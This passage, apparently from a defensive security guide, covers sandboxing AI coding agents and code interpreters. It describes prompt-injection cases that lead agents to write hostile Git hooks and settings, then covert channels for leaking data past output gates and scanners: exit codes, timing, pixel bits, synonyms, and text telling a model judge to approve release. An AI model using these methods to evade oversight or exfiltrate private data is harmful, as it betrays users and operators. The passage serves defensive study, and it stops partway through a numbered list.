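Most of these demonstrations gave the agent direct instructions. The researchers expect instructions hidden in a project's documentation to work too, which is reasonable, but they didn't measure how often these would succeed. Google lowered the severity of the Antigravity reports partly because an attacker would need to trick the user or get them to trust a hostile project. *GitPwned* (Fogel, 2026) did demonstrate a hidden instruction against Codex. The company that first checked Fogel's report couldn't reproduce the attack because the model refused to follow the instruction. Fogel replies that refusal varies between attempts and that nothing else would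 have stopped the command. He is right that a sandbox shouldn't depend on refusal, and a hostile package running in the sandbox could write many of the same files without involving the model.

Pillar has a commercial interest in these findings because it sells a product that monitors what happens to files after an agent writes them, and another company, Vanta, plans to buy Pillar. Its prediction of thousands more such flaws deserves some caution. The individual flaws are much better supported, since Cursor and OpenAI confirmed several by issuing fixes.

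### Blocking writes to settings

The most direct defence is to stop the agent from writing files that other programs will run. NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* treats this as mandatory for an agent's own settings, hooks and extensions, even when they are inside the workspace. It doesn't let the user approve exceptions, so anyone who wants to change one of these files has to edit it personally. This is strict but usually practical, because an agent fixing a bug rarely needs to change its own settings.

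The code editor Zed has a similar rule for Git. According to Zed's *Sandboxing*, commands in its sandbox can read Git's records and settings but can't write to them, even if the user approves broader write access.

Lisichkin doubts that any list can solve the problem. A list of forbidden files will always miss something, as Antigravity's did. A list of permitted files is better, but it is harder to maintain and still controls only what the agent writes. He thinks the lasting fix is for the editor to stop automatically running settings that an agent has written.

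Zed's documentation supports him. The sandbox covers only the agent's terminal commands and web requests. It doesn't cover the editor's own Git features, the ordinary terminal or the language servers, which are helper programs that analyse code as the developer types. Zed gives three examples of what an agent could do despite the sandbox:

- It could add a Rust macro (code that runs while a program is being built) to the project, and a language server would run it automatically.
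- It could change a build script that the developer later runs in the ordinary terminal.
- It could create a second Git project inside the first, with settings that it fully controls.

Developers use the agent to write code and build scripts, so any write rule that blocked these files would also stop it from doing its job. Write rules are worth having for settings files, but source code needs another defence.

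One option is to restrict the programs that read the files. NVIDIA recommends sandboxing the whole editor, along with its hooks and everything else it starts. If Cursor's extension had been under the same restrictions as the agent, replacing the interpreter would have gained the attacker very little. Developers can also build and test the agent's code in a sandbox. A sandboxed editor is less convenient because it can't easily use the passwords, other projects and tools on the developer's computer. The project still needs a fresh check before it goes anywhere with more access, such as a company's build server.

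Editors often ask whether the user trusts a folder before running anything in it. This can help with hostile files that were in a project before the agent started, which write rules don't affect, but only if the editor asks before any of the project's commands run. Infosecurity Magazine's *Cursor Security Bug Allowed Repositories to Execute Commands Before Trust Verification* reports that Cursor's command-line agent could run a downloaded project's commands before asking, and outside the sandbox even when the user had switched the sandbox on. Manifold Security reported the flaw on 20 July 2026. Cursor fixed the early running of commands within three days, but classed the report as having no security impact and published no advisory.

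An answer to the trust question can also go out of date. Check Point Research found that Codex CLI tied trust to a settings file's location rather than its contents, so an attacker could get a harmless version approved and replace it later. An editor can avoid this by storing a fingerprint of the approved contents and asking again if they change. NVIDIA advises against remembering approvals for dangerous actions at all.

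### Reviewing hidden files

Docker tells developers to treat files from its sandbox like a contribution from a stranger and review them before trusting them on the host. The agent can change any file in the workspace, including hidden ones. Docker recommends starting with `git diff`, but warns that it doesn't show changes to Git hooks, so developers have to check those separately.

By default, the comparison also omits new files that nobody has added to Git, so a newly created task file wouldn't appear. Git can list new files separately, but that list normally leaves out folders that developers have set Git to ignore. These usually include virtual environments, because they are large and easy to recreate, so the replaced interpreter could be missing from both the comparison and the list.

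Running the comparison can itself start the attack. In Fogel's Codex case, the agent used a supposedly safe command to change Git's settings so that Git would run the attacker's program the next time someone compared versions. OpenAI fixed that flaw on 4 February 2026, four weeks after his report. But an agent in Docker's default arrangement can write to Git's folder without such a flaw, so a developer who follows the advice to compare changes first might run hostile code. Fogel notes that a developer can block this method by overriding the setting each time. Other Git commands may still run other helpers. Zed warns that some terminals run Git every time they display a prompt, so just opening one in the project folder could start the attack.

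It is safer to review the agent's changes outside its workspace. The harness gives the agent a copy of the project and keeps the original where the agent can't write to it. When the agent finishes, a tool that ignores the project's settings compares every file in the two folders, including hidden files and those Git ignores. The developer then copies only the changes she accepts into the original, and never copies the `.git` folder. Docker's branch mode, which puts the agent's work on a separate line of Git history, doesn't provide this protection because the agent can still access the full project.

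This arrangement also prevents a hook or task from running on the host before it has been reviewed, provided that the editor never opens the agent's copy. The developer still has to recognise hostile code among the changes, which is hard if the agent has rewritten thousands of lines. She can reduce the work by rejecting virtual environments and finished programs and rebuilding them from source code she has checked.

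## Small signals in errors, timing and ordinary-looking output

An operator can close most of the routes described so far by refusing to pass on free text or files. The harness might report only whether the program succeeded, or return only a few numbers. Hostile code can still use the payroll to determine which permitted result it produces, and anyone who knows the rule it follows can infer payroll data from that result.

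### How much one run can reveal

Let m be the number of outcomes of a run that an observer can tell apart. One run can sort the possible secrets into at most m groups. A second run can split each group into at most m smaller ones, which makes m × m groups, and k runs make at most m^k. To single out one secret among N, the observer needs at least N groups. In bits, the limit is:

information from k runs ≤ k × log2(m)

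The limit holds even if the attacker rewrites the program after seeing each result, because each new program can split the remaining group into at most m parts. The channel capacity of one run, the most information it can carry, is log2(m) bits.

Suppose an attacker wants to learn Jones's salary, which is 48,200, and knows only that it is a whole number below 131,072. There are 2^17 possibilities, so identifying the salary takes 17 bits. If the harness reports only success or failure, each run gives one bit and the attacker needs 17 runs. The first program fails on purpose if the salary is 65,536 or more. It succeeds, so the salary must be lower. The next program tests 32,768, and each later run halves the remaining range.

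A Linux exit code has 256 possible values, so each run can leak eight bits. The salary needs 17 bits and two runs would give only 16, so the attacker needs three. The code can write 48,200 in base 256 as the digits 0, 188 and 72, and return one digit per run. If the harness accepts three integers from 0 to 999, one run is enough. Those integers have a billion possible combinations, or 29.9 bits, and the code can return 0, 48 and 200. It could use the remaining 12.9 bits to identify which of the 500 employees earns that amount.

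| What the harness returns | Bits per run | Runs for one salary | Runs for all 500 salaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success or failure | 1 | 17 | 8,500 |
| An exit code | 8 | 3 | 1,063 |
| Three integers from 0 to 999 | 29.9 | 1 | 285 |

It is easy to set m too low, because it has to count differences in running time, output length and crashes as well as the intended result. If an observer can distinguish ten running times, a harness that reports only success or failure has 20 possible outcomes. The attacker then needs four runs instead of 17 to learn Jones's salary.

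The absence of an action can also convey information. *Actions Speak Louder than Words* (2026) describes a web page that identifies which of four subtasks an AI agent is doing from the requests it receives. In one version, the page offers an optional resource in each round. A request stands for 1 and no request for 0, so two rounds are enough to distinguish four subtasks. Another version uses the order in which the agent fetches three resources, which gives six possibilities.

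### Queries that leak through time, state and refusals

The classic study of this problem, *Differential Privacy Under Fire* (Haeberlen, Pierce and Narayan, 2011), describes attacks on PINQ and Airavat, two research systems that let outsiders run their own code on private records. The systems returned only statistics, added random noise to hide any one person's contribution, and counted each query against a fixed "privacy budget". An attacker on the network could see the answer, when it arrived and whether the system had accepted the query.

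The researchers wrote three kinds of hostile query, each of which looked for one person's record:

- The timing attack returned zero for every row but paused if it found the record.
- The state attack set a shared variable when it found the record, and every later row then added one to the total. One person could therefore change the answer by far more than the noise could hide.
- The budget attack ran an expensive extra query if it found the record, and the attacker checked how much of the budget was left.

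PINQ was vulnerable to all three attacks. Airavat calculated how much of the budget each query would use before running it, which stopped the budget attack but not the timing attack. It also rejected any query that tried to change a shared variable. An attacker could write code that tried this only when it found a particular record, so a rejection revealed that the record was in the data.

Haeberlen and colleagues then built Fuzz, a system whose query language rules out the state and budget attacks. To stop the timing attack, Fuzz gives the code a fixed time for each row and waits out the remainder if the code finishes early. If the code runs over, Fuzz stops it, substitutes a preset default value and continues with the next row, so the attacker doesn't see the timeout.

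They tested five hostile queries on databases with and without the target person, running each combination 100 times. Without protection, four of the queries took about 1.2 to 1.6 seconds longer when the person was present. The running time of the fifth, which signalled by stopping early, differed by six milliseconds. With Fuzz, every difference was below a microsecond. Fuzz made ordinary queries 2.5 to 6.8 times slower, and the slowest took 12.7 seconds on 10,000 rows.

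Other researchers later broke Fuzz's guarantee with calculations on extremely small numbers, which some processors handle more slowly than ordinary ones. PINQ and Airavat were academic tools, so their particular flaws are now of historical interest, but a code interpreter gives attackers the same freedom. Boenisch, Munz and colleagues (2021) point out in *Side-channel attacks on query-based data anonymization* that a system that accepts queries as code exposes a full programming language to attack.

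### Hidden labels recovered from a score

A single number can reveal a lot if it is precise. *Climbing the Kaggle Leaderboard by Exploiting the Log-Loss Oracle* (Whitehill, 2017) showed this in a live competition on the data-science site Kaggle. Contestants had to sort 512 medical images into three categories without seeing the correct labels. They submitted a probability for each category, and the site returned one score measuring how far the probabilities were from the correct labels. Each contestant could submit five times a day.

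Whitehill inferred the labels from his contest scores, without training a program to classify the images. For most of the contest, he worked on six images at a time. Six images have 729 possible combinations of labels, and he chose probabilities that would give each combination a different score. For images he had already solved, he submitted the known answer. For the other unsolved images, he submitted equal probabilities, whose effect on the score he could calculate and subtract. He then searched the 729 combinations for the one that matched the score he received.

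After 98 submissions he had all 512 labels and a perfect score, which put him fourth out of 848 on the first-stage leaderboard. The labels hold about 811 bits, so he learned just over eight bits from each score on average. He was limited to six images at a time because he found no probabilities for seven that kept the 2,187 possible scores far enough apart.

The daily limit hardly mattered, since 98 submissions take only 20 days. If Kaggle had reported only whether a submission was better than the last one, he would have needed at least 812 submissions, which would have taken more than five months. Honest contestants would also have learned much less from each attempt.

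Kaggle's final ranking included images that the scores had never covered, and Whitehill fell to 225th. A contest organiser can hold some data back as a defence, but the analyst can't, because her chart has to include every salary.

### A trained model that carries its training data

Sometimes the approved result is a large file. *Machine Learning Models that Remember Too Much* (Song, Ristenpart and Shmatikov, 2017) considers a company that trains a model on private data with somebody else's code. The code runs in isolation, and the company then erases everything except the finished model. The attacker, who supplied the code, later gets a copy of the model or permission to use it.

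A model consists mostly of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The simplest attack trains the model normally, then overwrites the lowest bits of each parameter with compressed training data. These bits affect the model's predictions so little that the company is unlikely to notice. One text classifier had 2.6 million parameters of 32 bits each. Overwriting 22 bits of every parameter stored about 57 million bits, equivalent to 70% of its training data, and changed its accuracy by at most about 0.1 percentage points.

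Another attack works even if the attacker can only query the model. The hostile code adds made-up images to the training data, with labels that encode the secret. The model memorises these labels while learning its real task. The attacker later generates the same images, submits them and reads the secret from the model's answers. A model with only two possible outputs revealed 17 recognisable face photographs. Its accuracy fell only from 97.44% to 96.94%, but the attacker would have needed 170,000 queries, so a limit on the number of queries would have helped prevent the leak.

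The whole payroll would fit in about 7,300 parameters at 22 bits each. If the analyst asked for a model that predicts pay and then gave it to a recruitment firm, she could be giving away every salary. The models in the study were much smaller than today's, and Song and colleagues found that larger versions of one network memorised more. Rounding the parameters destroys data stored in their lowest bits but not data stored in memorised answers.

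### Charts, file details and word choice

The supplier can use hidden data only if he receives the file or text that contains it. Suppose the analyst puts her staff-cost chart in a presentation for him. Each pixel stores its red, green and blue levels as numbers from 0 to 255, and nobody can see a change of one, so the lowest bit of each number can carry hidden data. A chart of 800 by 600 pixels has 1.44 million of these bits, enough for nine copies of the payroll.

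A program can also hide data in a file's metadata, the information stored with the file. Image and office files often have fields for an author or a comment, and the program can also choose the file's name and modification time. A modification time within a two-day window can be any of 172,800 seconds, which is enough to encode one salary. For an image, the harness can prevent this by copying only the pixels into a new file outside the sandbox and setting the name and date itself. The copy would still contain anything hidden in the pixels.

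Text can hide data in its wording. A summary that chooses between two synonyms, such as "staff" and "employees", in 17 places can encode Jones's salary and still read normally. The order of items can also hide data. Nine charts have 362,880 possible orders, so their order alone could encode the salary.

*An Application-Layer Multi-Modal Covert-Channel Reference Monitor for LLM Agent Egress* (Metere, 2026) tests a filter against 15 programs that hide data in text, images and sound. By default, the filter removes invisible characters, replaces look-alike letters from other alphabets and puts the fields of structured data in a standard order. These steps completely blocked the channels they were meant for. Data hidden in spacing, punctuation, synonyms or base64 still got through, because the default setting only logged it. The strictest setting blocked every text channel in the test, partly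 by replacing synonyms with one standard word.

The strict setting can damage legitimate output, such as a long block of code or a formatted table, so Metere doesn't turn it on from the start. In images, the filter rounds each colour to 64 levels, which destroys the two lowest bits with little visible change, but an attacker who knows this can use the third bit. The filter also can't remove signals in an image's overall brightness without ruining the picture, so it limits them to eight levels. That leaves three bits per image, so six charts could still leak a salary.

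These results call for some caution because Metere works for Enclawed, the company named on the paper, and tested his own filter against encoders he had written himself, with 20 trials for each text channel. A result of 100% means that those encoders failed, but other encodings might still work.

### Signals between sandboxes on one machine

Two sandboxes with no connection between them may still share a processor, memory and disk. Suppose the supplier rents a sandbox on the machine that holds the payroll. Hostile code running alongside the payroll data can send him a 1 by filling the processor's cache, a small, fast memory that both sandboxes share, or a 0 by staying idle. The supplier's program repeatedly times reads of its own data, which take longer during a 1 because the data has to come from slower memory. Lampson described the same idea in 1973 using disk traffic and system load.

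Haeberlen and colleagues consider such channels essentially impossible to eliminate if the attacker can run programs on the same computer. Fuzz's protection therefore depends on a dedicated machine that the attacker can reach only over the network. An operator who copies Fuzz's fixed running times on shared hardware can't count on the same protection.

It is hard for the attacker to get a program onto the right machine at the right moment, because cloud companies decide where each sandbox runs and many sandboxes last only minutes. But even a slow signal can leak useful data. At a hypothetical one bit a second, a 20-minute session could carry 70 salaries, though the whole payroll file would take about 44 hours. The surest defence is to give sensitive jobs a machine of their own, which costs more because the machine sits idle between jobs.

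### Fixed times, uniform errors and run limits

*AgenticOS* (2026) describes an operating system design for AI agents. Because nobody can remove covert channels completely, the design is meant to make them too slow to be useful. It sends outside requests in fixed time windows, pads outputs to a fixed size and limits their rate. A code interpreter's harness can take similar steps.

**Fixed running time.** If the harness always reports back after exactly 30 seconds, timing no longer adds to m, but a user whose program finishes in two seconds has to wait another 28. The harness also has to stop any program still running at 30 seconds, and if it reports the timeout separately, that becomes another outcome.

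A random delay adds less overhead but gives weaker protection, because an attacker who can repeat a run 100 times and average the results cuts the random variation to a tenth. Metere found that rounding the times when messages were sent left about a fifth of the timing channel open, while sending them at a constant pace closed it.

**Uniform errors.** The harness can replace every error message and exit code with the word "failed". This reduces 256 exit codes to two outcomes, but the model then can't tell a typo from a missing file. To avoid this, the harness can let the model develop its program on made-up payroll data with full error messages, and run only the finished program on the real data. Success or failure still reveals one bit. Returning a default value after a failure, as Fuzz does for each row, removes that bit, but an honest user may then mistake the default for a real result.

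A cap on the number of runs directly limits the total leaked, but it has to be very low to protect a salary. Ten runs that each reveal only success or failure narrow Jones's pay to a range of 128, which for most purposes is as useful as the exact figure. Five runs narrow it to a range of 4,096, and a model that needs several attempts to fix its program could easily use that many on an honest task.

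The limit has to apply to the data, because an attacker can open several accounts or start new sessions. Haeberlen and colleagues attach their budget to the database for this reason, and once it runs out, nobody may query that database again. The harness must also count runs whose results it withholds. In *MammothDP*, Kirschte, Peinemann and colleagues (2026) found that an earlier protection for secure hardware limited only the release of results. An attacker who controlled the server could restore an earlier state, repeat the computation and collect timing measurements each time. The design in *MammothDP* limits the computation itself.

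### Adding noise with differential privacy

Noise can also protect the approved numbers themselves, and differential privacy states how much protection it gives. Take two databases, b and b′, that differ in one person's row. A randomised query q is ε-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible answers:

Pr[q(b) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[q(b′) ∈ S]

The smaller ε (epsilon) is, the less any one row can affect the answer. At ε = 0.1, changing Jones's row can make an answer at most about 10.5% more likely. The values of ε add up over several queries, and a privacy budget counts the total. A common weaker version adds a small number δ (delta) to the right-hand side.

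The usual way to meet the definition is to add random noise in proportion to the most that one row could change the answer. Suppose the company's 500 salaries average 48,000 and total 24 million a year. Changing one row could move that total by up to 131,071. Dividing by an ε of 0.1 gives an average error of about 1.3 million, or 5%, which might be acceptable. But the analyst wants twelve monthly totals of about two million each, and protecting them together at the same ε gives each one an average error of about 1.3 million, which would make her chart useless. At ε = 1 the errors would be a tenth as large and the chart readable, but changing Jones's row could make some answers 2.7 times as likely.

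Differential privacy protects individuals but not facts about the whole group. If the supplier wants to know the company's total staff cost for a negotiation, he may learn enough from the noisy total. The protection also depends on trusted software, running outside the hostile code, to add the noise and limit how much each row can change the answer. That software can make subtle mistakes. As *Are We There Yet?* (2021) explains, computers can't represent every real number, so some noisy answers are possible only for certain original values and can reveal them.

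The definition doesn't cover running time either, as *A Framework for Differential Privacy Against Timing Attacks* (2024) points out. Kirschte and colleagues trained models with a method that satisfies differential privacy at ε = 0.1, using three records in some runs and a dataset that differed by one record in others. From the running time alone, an attacker could recognise 29% of the runs that included the extra record, with false alarms in 0.2% of the others. If the guarantee had covered running time, the attacker could have recognised only about 0.22%, ignoring δ. The tiny dataset exaggerates the effect, since one more row among 500 would change the time far less, but the guarantee is supposed to hold for any dataset.

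Ratliff and Vadhan (2025), in *Securing Unbounded Differential Privacy Against Timing Attacks*, study a definition that applies the same inequality to the answer and the running time together. If the maximum size of the database is public, the operator can satisfy this definition by making every run take as long as the slowest possible one. This would suit the payroll, because the number of staff is probably not secret.

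If the database's size is secret and has no upper limit, no fixed running time is long enough. Ratliff and Vadhan prove that in this case a program that meets the strict definition, with δ = 0, must sometimes give a useless answer. It stops quickly on an empty database, so it must occasionally stop just as quickly on a huge one, before it could have read much of the data. Random delays avoid this problem but meet only the weaker definition, with δ > 0. The known method also works only for programs whose running time grows no faster than the data. Kirschte and colleagues also limit the timing leak without claiming to remove it.

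### When a slow channel is worth using

Slow channels become attractive to an attacker when the operator has closed the easier routes and the secret is small. An attacker who can get the model to print the payroll has no reason to send it one bit at a time. A 128-bit encryption key can be leaked through 128 runs that each succeed or fail, 16 exit codes, or five sets of three integers. Some secrets fit in a single bit, such as whether a company plans to dismiss a particular employee.

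Automation also makes slow channels more practical. Leaking all 500 salaries would take 8,500 success-or-failure runs, or 85 minutes at the 100 requests a minute that OpenAI allows an organisation. Thousands of deliberate failures would probably look suspicious in a log, but the 17 runs needed for one salary might not if they were spread over a working day.

The attacker also has to see whether each run succeeds or fails. A hostile customer using a public assistant can see this, so he could use it to read a price list that the assistant refuses to print. The supplier, who can't see the results, would do better to hide the salaries in something the analyst is likely to send him, such as the chart.

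## Limiting and checking what leaves the sandbox

Each defence so far covers one route. An operator can apply many of them in one place with an output gate, a trusted program between the sandbox and every recipient. The model, the analyst, the logs and the support staff then receive only what the gate releases. The gate must run outside the sandbox, where hostile code can't change it, and be the only route out of the sandbox.

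Defence and intelligence organisations have long used similar designs to move data between systems with different levels of secrecy. The current British guidance, NCSC's *Cross domain approach and architecture* (2026), is for any organisation that expects targeted attacks and would be badly harmed by one. According to Digital Watch's *NCSC publishes new cross-domain architecture guidance*, the agency describes a pipeline of functions that build confidence in data as it moves between zones.

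### From declared output to release

Suppose the application declares before the payroll run that the job will produce twelve monthly staff-cost totals and nothing else. A gate for this job could work like this:

1. It accepts one small file with an agreed name and discards everything else, including printed text and error messages. For classified systems, New Zealand's signals intelligence agency, GCSB, similarly requires agencies to define strictly which file types may cross between networks, and to block programs and active content.
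2. It parses the file against a fixed format of twelve lines, each with a month number and a whole number below ten million. If anything differs, it rejects the file without trying to repair it and reports only "failed".
3. It writes a new file from the twelve numbers and deletes the original.
4. It scans the new file for anything that shouldn't be there, such as an access key.
5. It logs the file, its recipient and the decision. *E-Research Institutional Cloud Architecture (ERICA)*, a design for research facilities, keeps a full copy of every exported file. This helps after a suspected leak, but the copies need as much protection as the payroll.
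6. It releases the file or holds it for a person to review.

Rebuilding the file in step 3 is stronger than inspecting it, because the gate only has to copy what the job needs, whereas an inspector has to recognise everything harmful. An Excel workbook is a compressed bundle of smaller files that can hold hidden sheets, comments, author names and unused styles, and an inspector would have to check all of them. The gate reads twelve numbers and writes them to a new file, so anything hidden elsewhere is left out, even if nobody knew it was there. Rebuilding also helps when two programs read the same file differently, such as when an inspector treats something as a harmless table and Excel treats it as a formula.

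Complicated formats need complicated parsers, which are more likely to have flaws that a hostile file can exploit. Everfox's *Implementing the UK National Cyber Security Centre Principles for Cross Domain Solutions* (2024), a brochure from a company that sells such gates, recommends converting complex data into a simple type and then verifying the simple version. As with cleaning a workbook, the operator can do the conversion in a separate sandbox, so the gate has very little to parse. The payroll run doesn't need this conversion, because the code can write plain numbers from the start.

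### What text, tables and charts still allow

Rebuilding doesn't prevent leaks through the values themselves, because hostile code chooses the twelve numbers and can use them to encode salaries. The table shows the capacity bound for several kinds of output, at 17 bits per salary.

| What the gate releases | Most it can carry | Salaries that would fit |
|---|---|---|
| An 800 by 600 chart drawn by the sandboxed code | At least 1.44 million bits | All 500, with names |
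| 1,000 characters of free text | 6,570 bits | 386 |
| Twelve whole numbers below ten million | 279 bits | 16 |
| The same numbers rounded to the nearest thousand | 159 bits | 9 |
| A chart drawn by the harness, with twelve bars that can each have 256 heights | 96 bits | 5 |

The difference between the two charts is large because the harness, not the hostile code, controls everything in the image except the bar heights. The benefit disappears if the harness also prints the exact totals above the bars or attaches them as a data table.

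Sending 16 salaries in the fixed table would make the totals absurd, and the analyst would probably notice. A more careful attacker would change only the last three digits of the correct totals. Those digits could still carry seven salaries, and each monthly total of about two million would be wrong by at most 999. Rounding to the nearest thousand removes those digits, although the code could then alter the thousands instead.

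For a calculation this simple, the harness can add up the payroll itself and reject any total that doesn't match. Hostile code can then choose only between returning the correct total and failing. The same check is harder for a complicated forecast, because the operator would need a trusted program that makes the same forecast.

A fixed format also protects the model. Twelve numbers can't contain an instruction for the model to follow or a web address for its display to fetch. A single free-text column would remove this protection. If the chart needs department names, the gate should accept only names from a list that the application supplied.

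The drawback is that someone has to know the format of the answer in advance. Nobody does when an analyst is exploring an unfamiliar file or a model is debugging its crashed program. For these jobs the operator has to let some free text through, and many operators will rely on a scanner to check it.

### How much scanners miss

Companies use data leakage prevention tools to search outgoing messages and files for sensitive content. *Attestation is All You Need* (2026) notes that these tools work when a leak has a recognisable signature or context, or breaks a stated policy. A credit card number has a fixed length and a check digit, but an employee's five-digit salary could equally be an invoice total.

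Hostile code can also disguise the data. *The Framing Gap* (2026) found that scanners matching plain text miss encoded secrets, and that scanners that decode text first catch only the encodings their designers anticipated. Paraphrase causes a similar problem, since a search for Jones's salary of 48,200 would miss "Jones earns a little under fifty thousand", which gives away most of the secret.

Several recent studies have evaluated scanners on text from AI agents. *When Agents Talk, Secrets Travel* (2026) tested pattern matching combined with name recognition, then a language model as a judge. *Observable Channels, Not Just Storage* (2026) compared exact matching with labels for whether each output disclosed something sensitive. *Facts Without Rules* (2026) and *AgentLeak* (2026) both used a model to detect disclosures by meaning.

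| Scanner | Source | Leaks caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patterns and name recognition | *When Agents Talk, Secrets Travel* | 85.0%, 65.1% or 36.0%, depending on the type of value | Not stated |
| Model as judge | *When Agents Talk, Secrets Travel* | 39 of 40 | 0 of 20 harmless texts |
| Exact matching | *Observable Channels, Not Just Storage* | 88 of 100 | 0 of 100 harmless outputs |
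| Model as judge | *Facts Without Rules* | 97.8% and 94.9%, for outputs from two models | Under 3% of its alarms |
| Model as judge | *AgentLeak* | 92.6% | Under 5% of harmless texts |

The 36.0% figure is for values that are sensitive only because of their context, arguably the closest match to a salary in a table. Judges did much better, but the evidence for them is weaker than it appears. With only 20 harmless texts, a judge that wrongly flags one in ten would still have about a 12% chance of flagging none of them. *AgentLeak* set its threshold using only English text, and *Facts Without Rules* reports its rates for one audited setting.

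Even a low false-alarm rate can overwhelm the staff who handle alarms. If one output in 1,000 contains a leak and the judge wrongly flags 5% of the rest, it will raise about 50 false alarms for every leak.

These figures provide little evidence of how well a judge would detect data deliberately hidden in the last digits of a table, where there is no meaning to recognise. The judge is also a language model, so text from hostile code could include instructions to approve its release. An operator should give the judge no tools and accept only "release" or "hold" from it.

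Scanners are still worth running because they use few resources and catch accidental leaks. An operator can also plant a fake employee with an unusual name in the payroll and search the output for that name. *AgentLeak* uses such markers and reports no false positives from them, since a legitimate result should not contain them. A hostile program that encodes its output would still get past the search.

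### How research facilities check results

Secure research facilities have dealt with a similar problem for about two decades. Researchers analyse confidential records, such as health or tax data, on computers with restricted internet access, and staff check the results before they leave. Many facilities follow the Five Safes, which OpenSAFELY's *"Safe Outputs" and requesting release of files from the Level 4 Server* sets out as five questions:

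- Safe projects: is the research a worthwhile reason to use the records?
- Safe people: can the facility trust those who will do the work?
- Safe data: how easily could somebody recognise a person in the records?
- Safe settings: does the facility control access properly?
- Safe outputs: could the released results still expose anyone?

Green, Kendal and colleagues (2024) give practical advice on the last of these in *Setting up output checking processes*. They recommend that two people check each result, the second only if the first approves it. They also say that researchers should submit statistics in an agreed set of formats and leave out unrestricted log files, which mix code with results nobody needs, and that the facility should record every decision. All of these practices would suit an output gate.

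The important difference is that Green and colleagues assume researchers aren't hiding information in their files, and say there is good evidence for this. Checkers in such a facility look for honest mistakes, such as a table that describes only two patients. They would probably approve twelve plausible totals with seven salaries hidden in their last digits.

Some facilities have also trusted people to use the check, an approach that would be useless with untrusted code. *The challenges of replication* describes one English health-data service, the GMCR, where another analyst had to check results before export but no technical mechanism enforced the rule. Its developers planned to enforce the check in the next version.

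### Small groups and subtraction

The most common check is a minimum cell count, which requires every figure in a table to describe at least a certain number of people. Alves and Ritchie show in *Runners, repeaters, strangers and aliens* how easily a table can satisfy this rule and still disclose information about individuals. One of their invented tables lists 20 men with diabetes, well above the usual minimum, and states that 90% of them lack a genetic marker. The other 10% are two identifiable men. Another table shows that all 20 men are overweight, which reveals something about each of them however large the group is.

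Ritchie (2022), in *10 is the safest number that there's ever been*, calls the choice of a minimum group size an unsolved problem. Ten is popular partly because of an analysis, now lost, from the UK's Office for National Statistics in the early 2000s. It suggested that opportunities to learn about a person by subtracting one result from another fall very quickly once the minimum exceeds five or six, so ten seemed very safe. The analysis would be weak support for an output gate because it used random data, and hostile code can choose its groups on purpose.

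Suppose the gate requires at least ten people behind every figure. On Monday, a program computes the sales department's total annual pay and gets 600,000 for 12 people. On Tuesday, another program leaves out anyone who joined in March and gets 551,800 for 11 people. Both totals pass. But if Jones was the only person who joined in March, subtracting the second total from the first gives Jones's salary of 48,200.

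Rounding can prevent this if it is coarse enough. Rounding the totals to the nearest 10,000 gives 600,000 and 550,000, which still places the salary between 40,000 and 60,000. Rounding to the nearest 100,000 makes both totals 600,000, so their difference is zero. OpenSAFELY's *Updated disclosure control guidance* requires researchers to round counts as well as remove low ones, because checkers can't compare each result with everything already public. Rounding is cruder than the calibrated noise of differential privacy, and a program that can run many queries could search for groups whose totals fall just on either side of a rounding boundary.

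A gate that checks one output at a time can't detect subtraction. To do so, it would have to keep a record of earlier releases from the same data, whoever requested them, and compare each new table with all of them. Research facilities haven't managed to automate this comparison. *Semi-Automated Checking of Research Outputs (SACRO)*, a 2023 project report by Smith, Albashir and colleagues, calls it a major headache with no satisfactory solution.

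### The cost of checking, and what software can do

According to DARE UK's *SACRO* project page, two expert staff typically check each output, which is expensive and can delay research. Smith and colleagues report that in 2023 a check could take more than ten days at some busier facilities, and usually longer for trained models. Green and colleagues found little agreement on how to measure the work, so the delay is clearer than the number of staff hours involved.

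SACRO tries to reduce this work with replacements for ordinary analysis commands. Its table command, for example, produces the table, tests it against the facility's limits and records the result for a human checker. It can also blank out small cells. Staff at Grampian Data Safe Haven in Scotland ran SACRO on past projects and found it as accurate as a human checker. That is encouraging, but the test covered only one site, and the report gives no figures.

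*A multi-language toolkit for the semi-automated checking of research outputs* (2022) explains that the underlying tool didn't look for subtraction across tables partly because facilities often lack clear rules for it. In a more recent update, Green reports that data services have begun trying SACRO in their own work and have had trouble with older software versions and unfamiliar commands.

SACRO is designed to support human staff, not replace them. It also runs in the same session as the researcher's code, which is a more basic limitation for a code interpreter. Hostile code could probably change SACRO's report, so a gate on the sandbox's output would have to repeat the tests outside the sandbox.

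Alves and Ritchie estimate from experience that 80% to 90% of requests are routine enough for software or junior staff to handle. They prefer a strict default limit with exceptions that researchers can argue for, because a rule without exceptions has to be loose enough not to block useful work. Their argument is convincing for people, who value their access and rarely abuse it, but not for a model, because injected instructions could make it write a persuasive request for an exception.

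Norway's microdata.no is a better guide for code interpreters, which produce results in seconds and can't wait days for a decision. It checks everything automatically, refuses any output that no rule covers, and at first required at least 1,000 observations for tables. Users have liked it because they get an answer at once. The analyst couldn't use a service this strict for a payroll of 500 people, though a company with 50,000 employees could.

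A trained model is harder to check because a gate can't reduce it to a few values. Smith and colleagues built tools that attack a model before release to see what it reveals about its training data. By 2023 they felt able to make reasonable recommendations only for models built from decision trees, so their recommendations don't cover language models.

### Supplying less data

Green and colleagues say that a facility without the staff to check results should put more protection into the data instead. Data archives already do this when they let people download files with less detail. In the payroll run, the operator could remove every column that the chart doesn't need. Without names and staff numbers, hostile code could still leak 500 salaries, but not whose they were. The operator should also shuffle the rows, because alphabetical order could help someone identify people even without the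 names. Even then, somebody who knows that the director earns the most could pick out that salary.

Developing the program on artificial records lets the model see full error messages and also keeps real records out of most runs. *Implementation of a National Synthetic Data Infrastructure for Privacy-Preserving Analytical Workflows* describes how, in the Czech health service, researchers develop their queries on artificial records and authorised staff then run the finished queries on the real ones. As a rule, staff remove, merge or alter results for groups of fewer than ten before release. The same approach would suit the analyst's chart, but artificial data may not contain the odd dates and missing values that make programs fail on real files.

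### A fresh sandbox, closed before the data arrives

Starting each task in a new sandbox and deleting it afterwards enforces Lampson's rule that a confined program should keep no information between runs. A hostile package from the supplier's job is then no longer there to read the payroll in the next one. The new sandbox must start from a clean image, since a copy of the old one would include the package. The model must also start afresh, because if it still has the payroll in its context or memory, it can copy it into the new sandbox.

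Many jobs need a network connection at some point, even if only to install a chart library. Vercel's *Sandbox firewall* documentation describes a sandbox that starts with internet access, fetches what it needs and then loses all outbound access, including DNS, before the untrusted program starts. A Vercel post, *A sandbox without a network boundary is only half a sandbox* (Tuttle, 2026), similarly advises removing access to package registries.

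For private data the order needs to be stricter:

1. Start a clean sandbox and install the packages.
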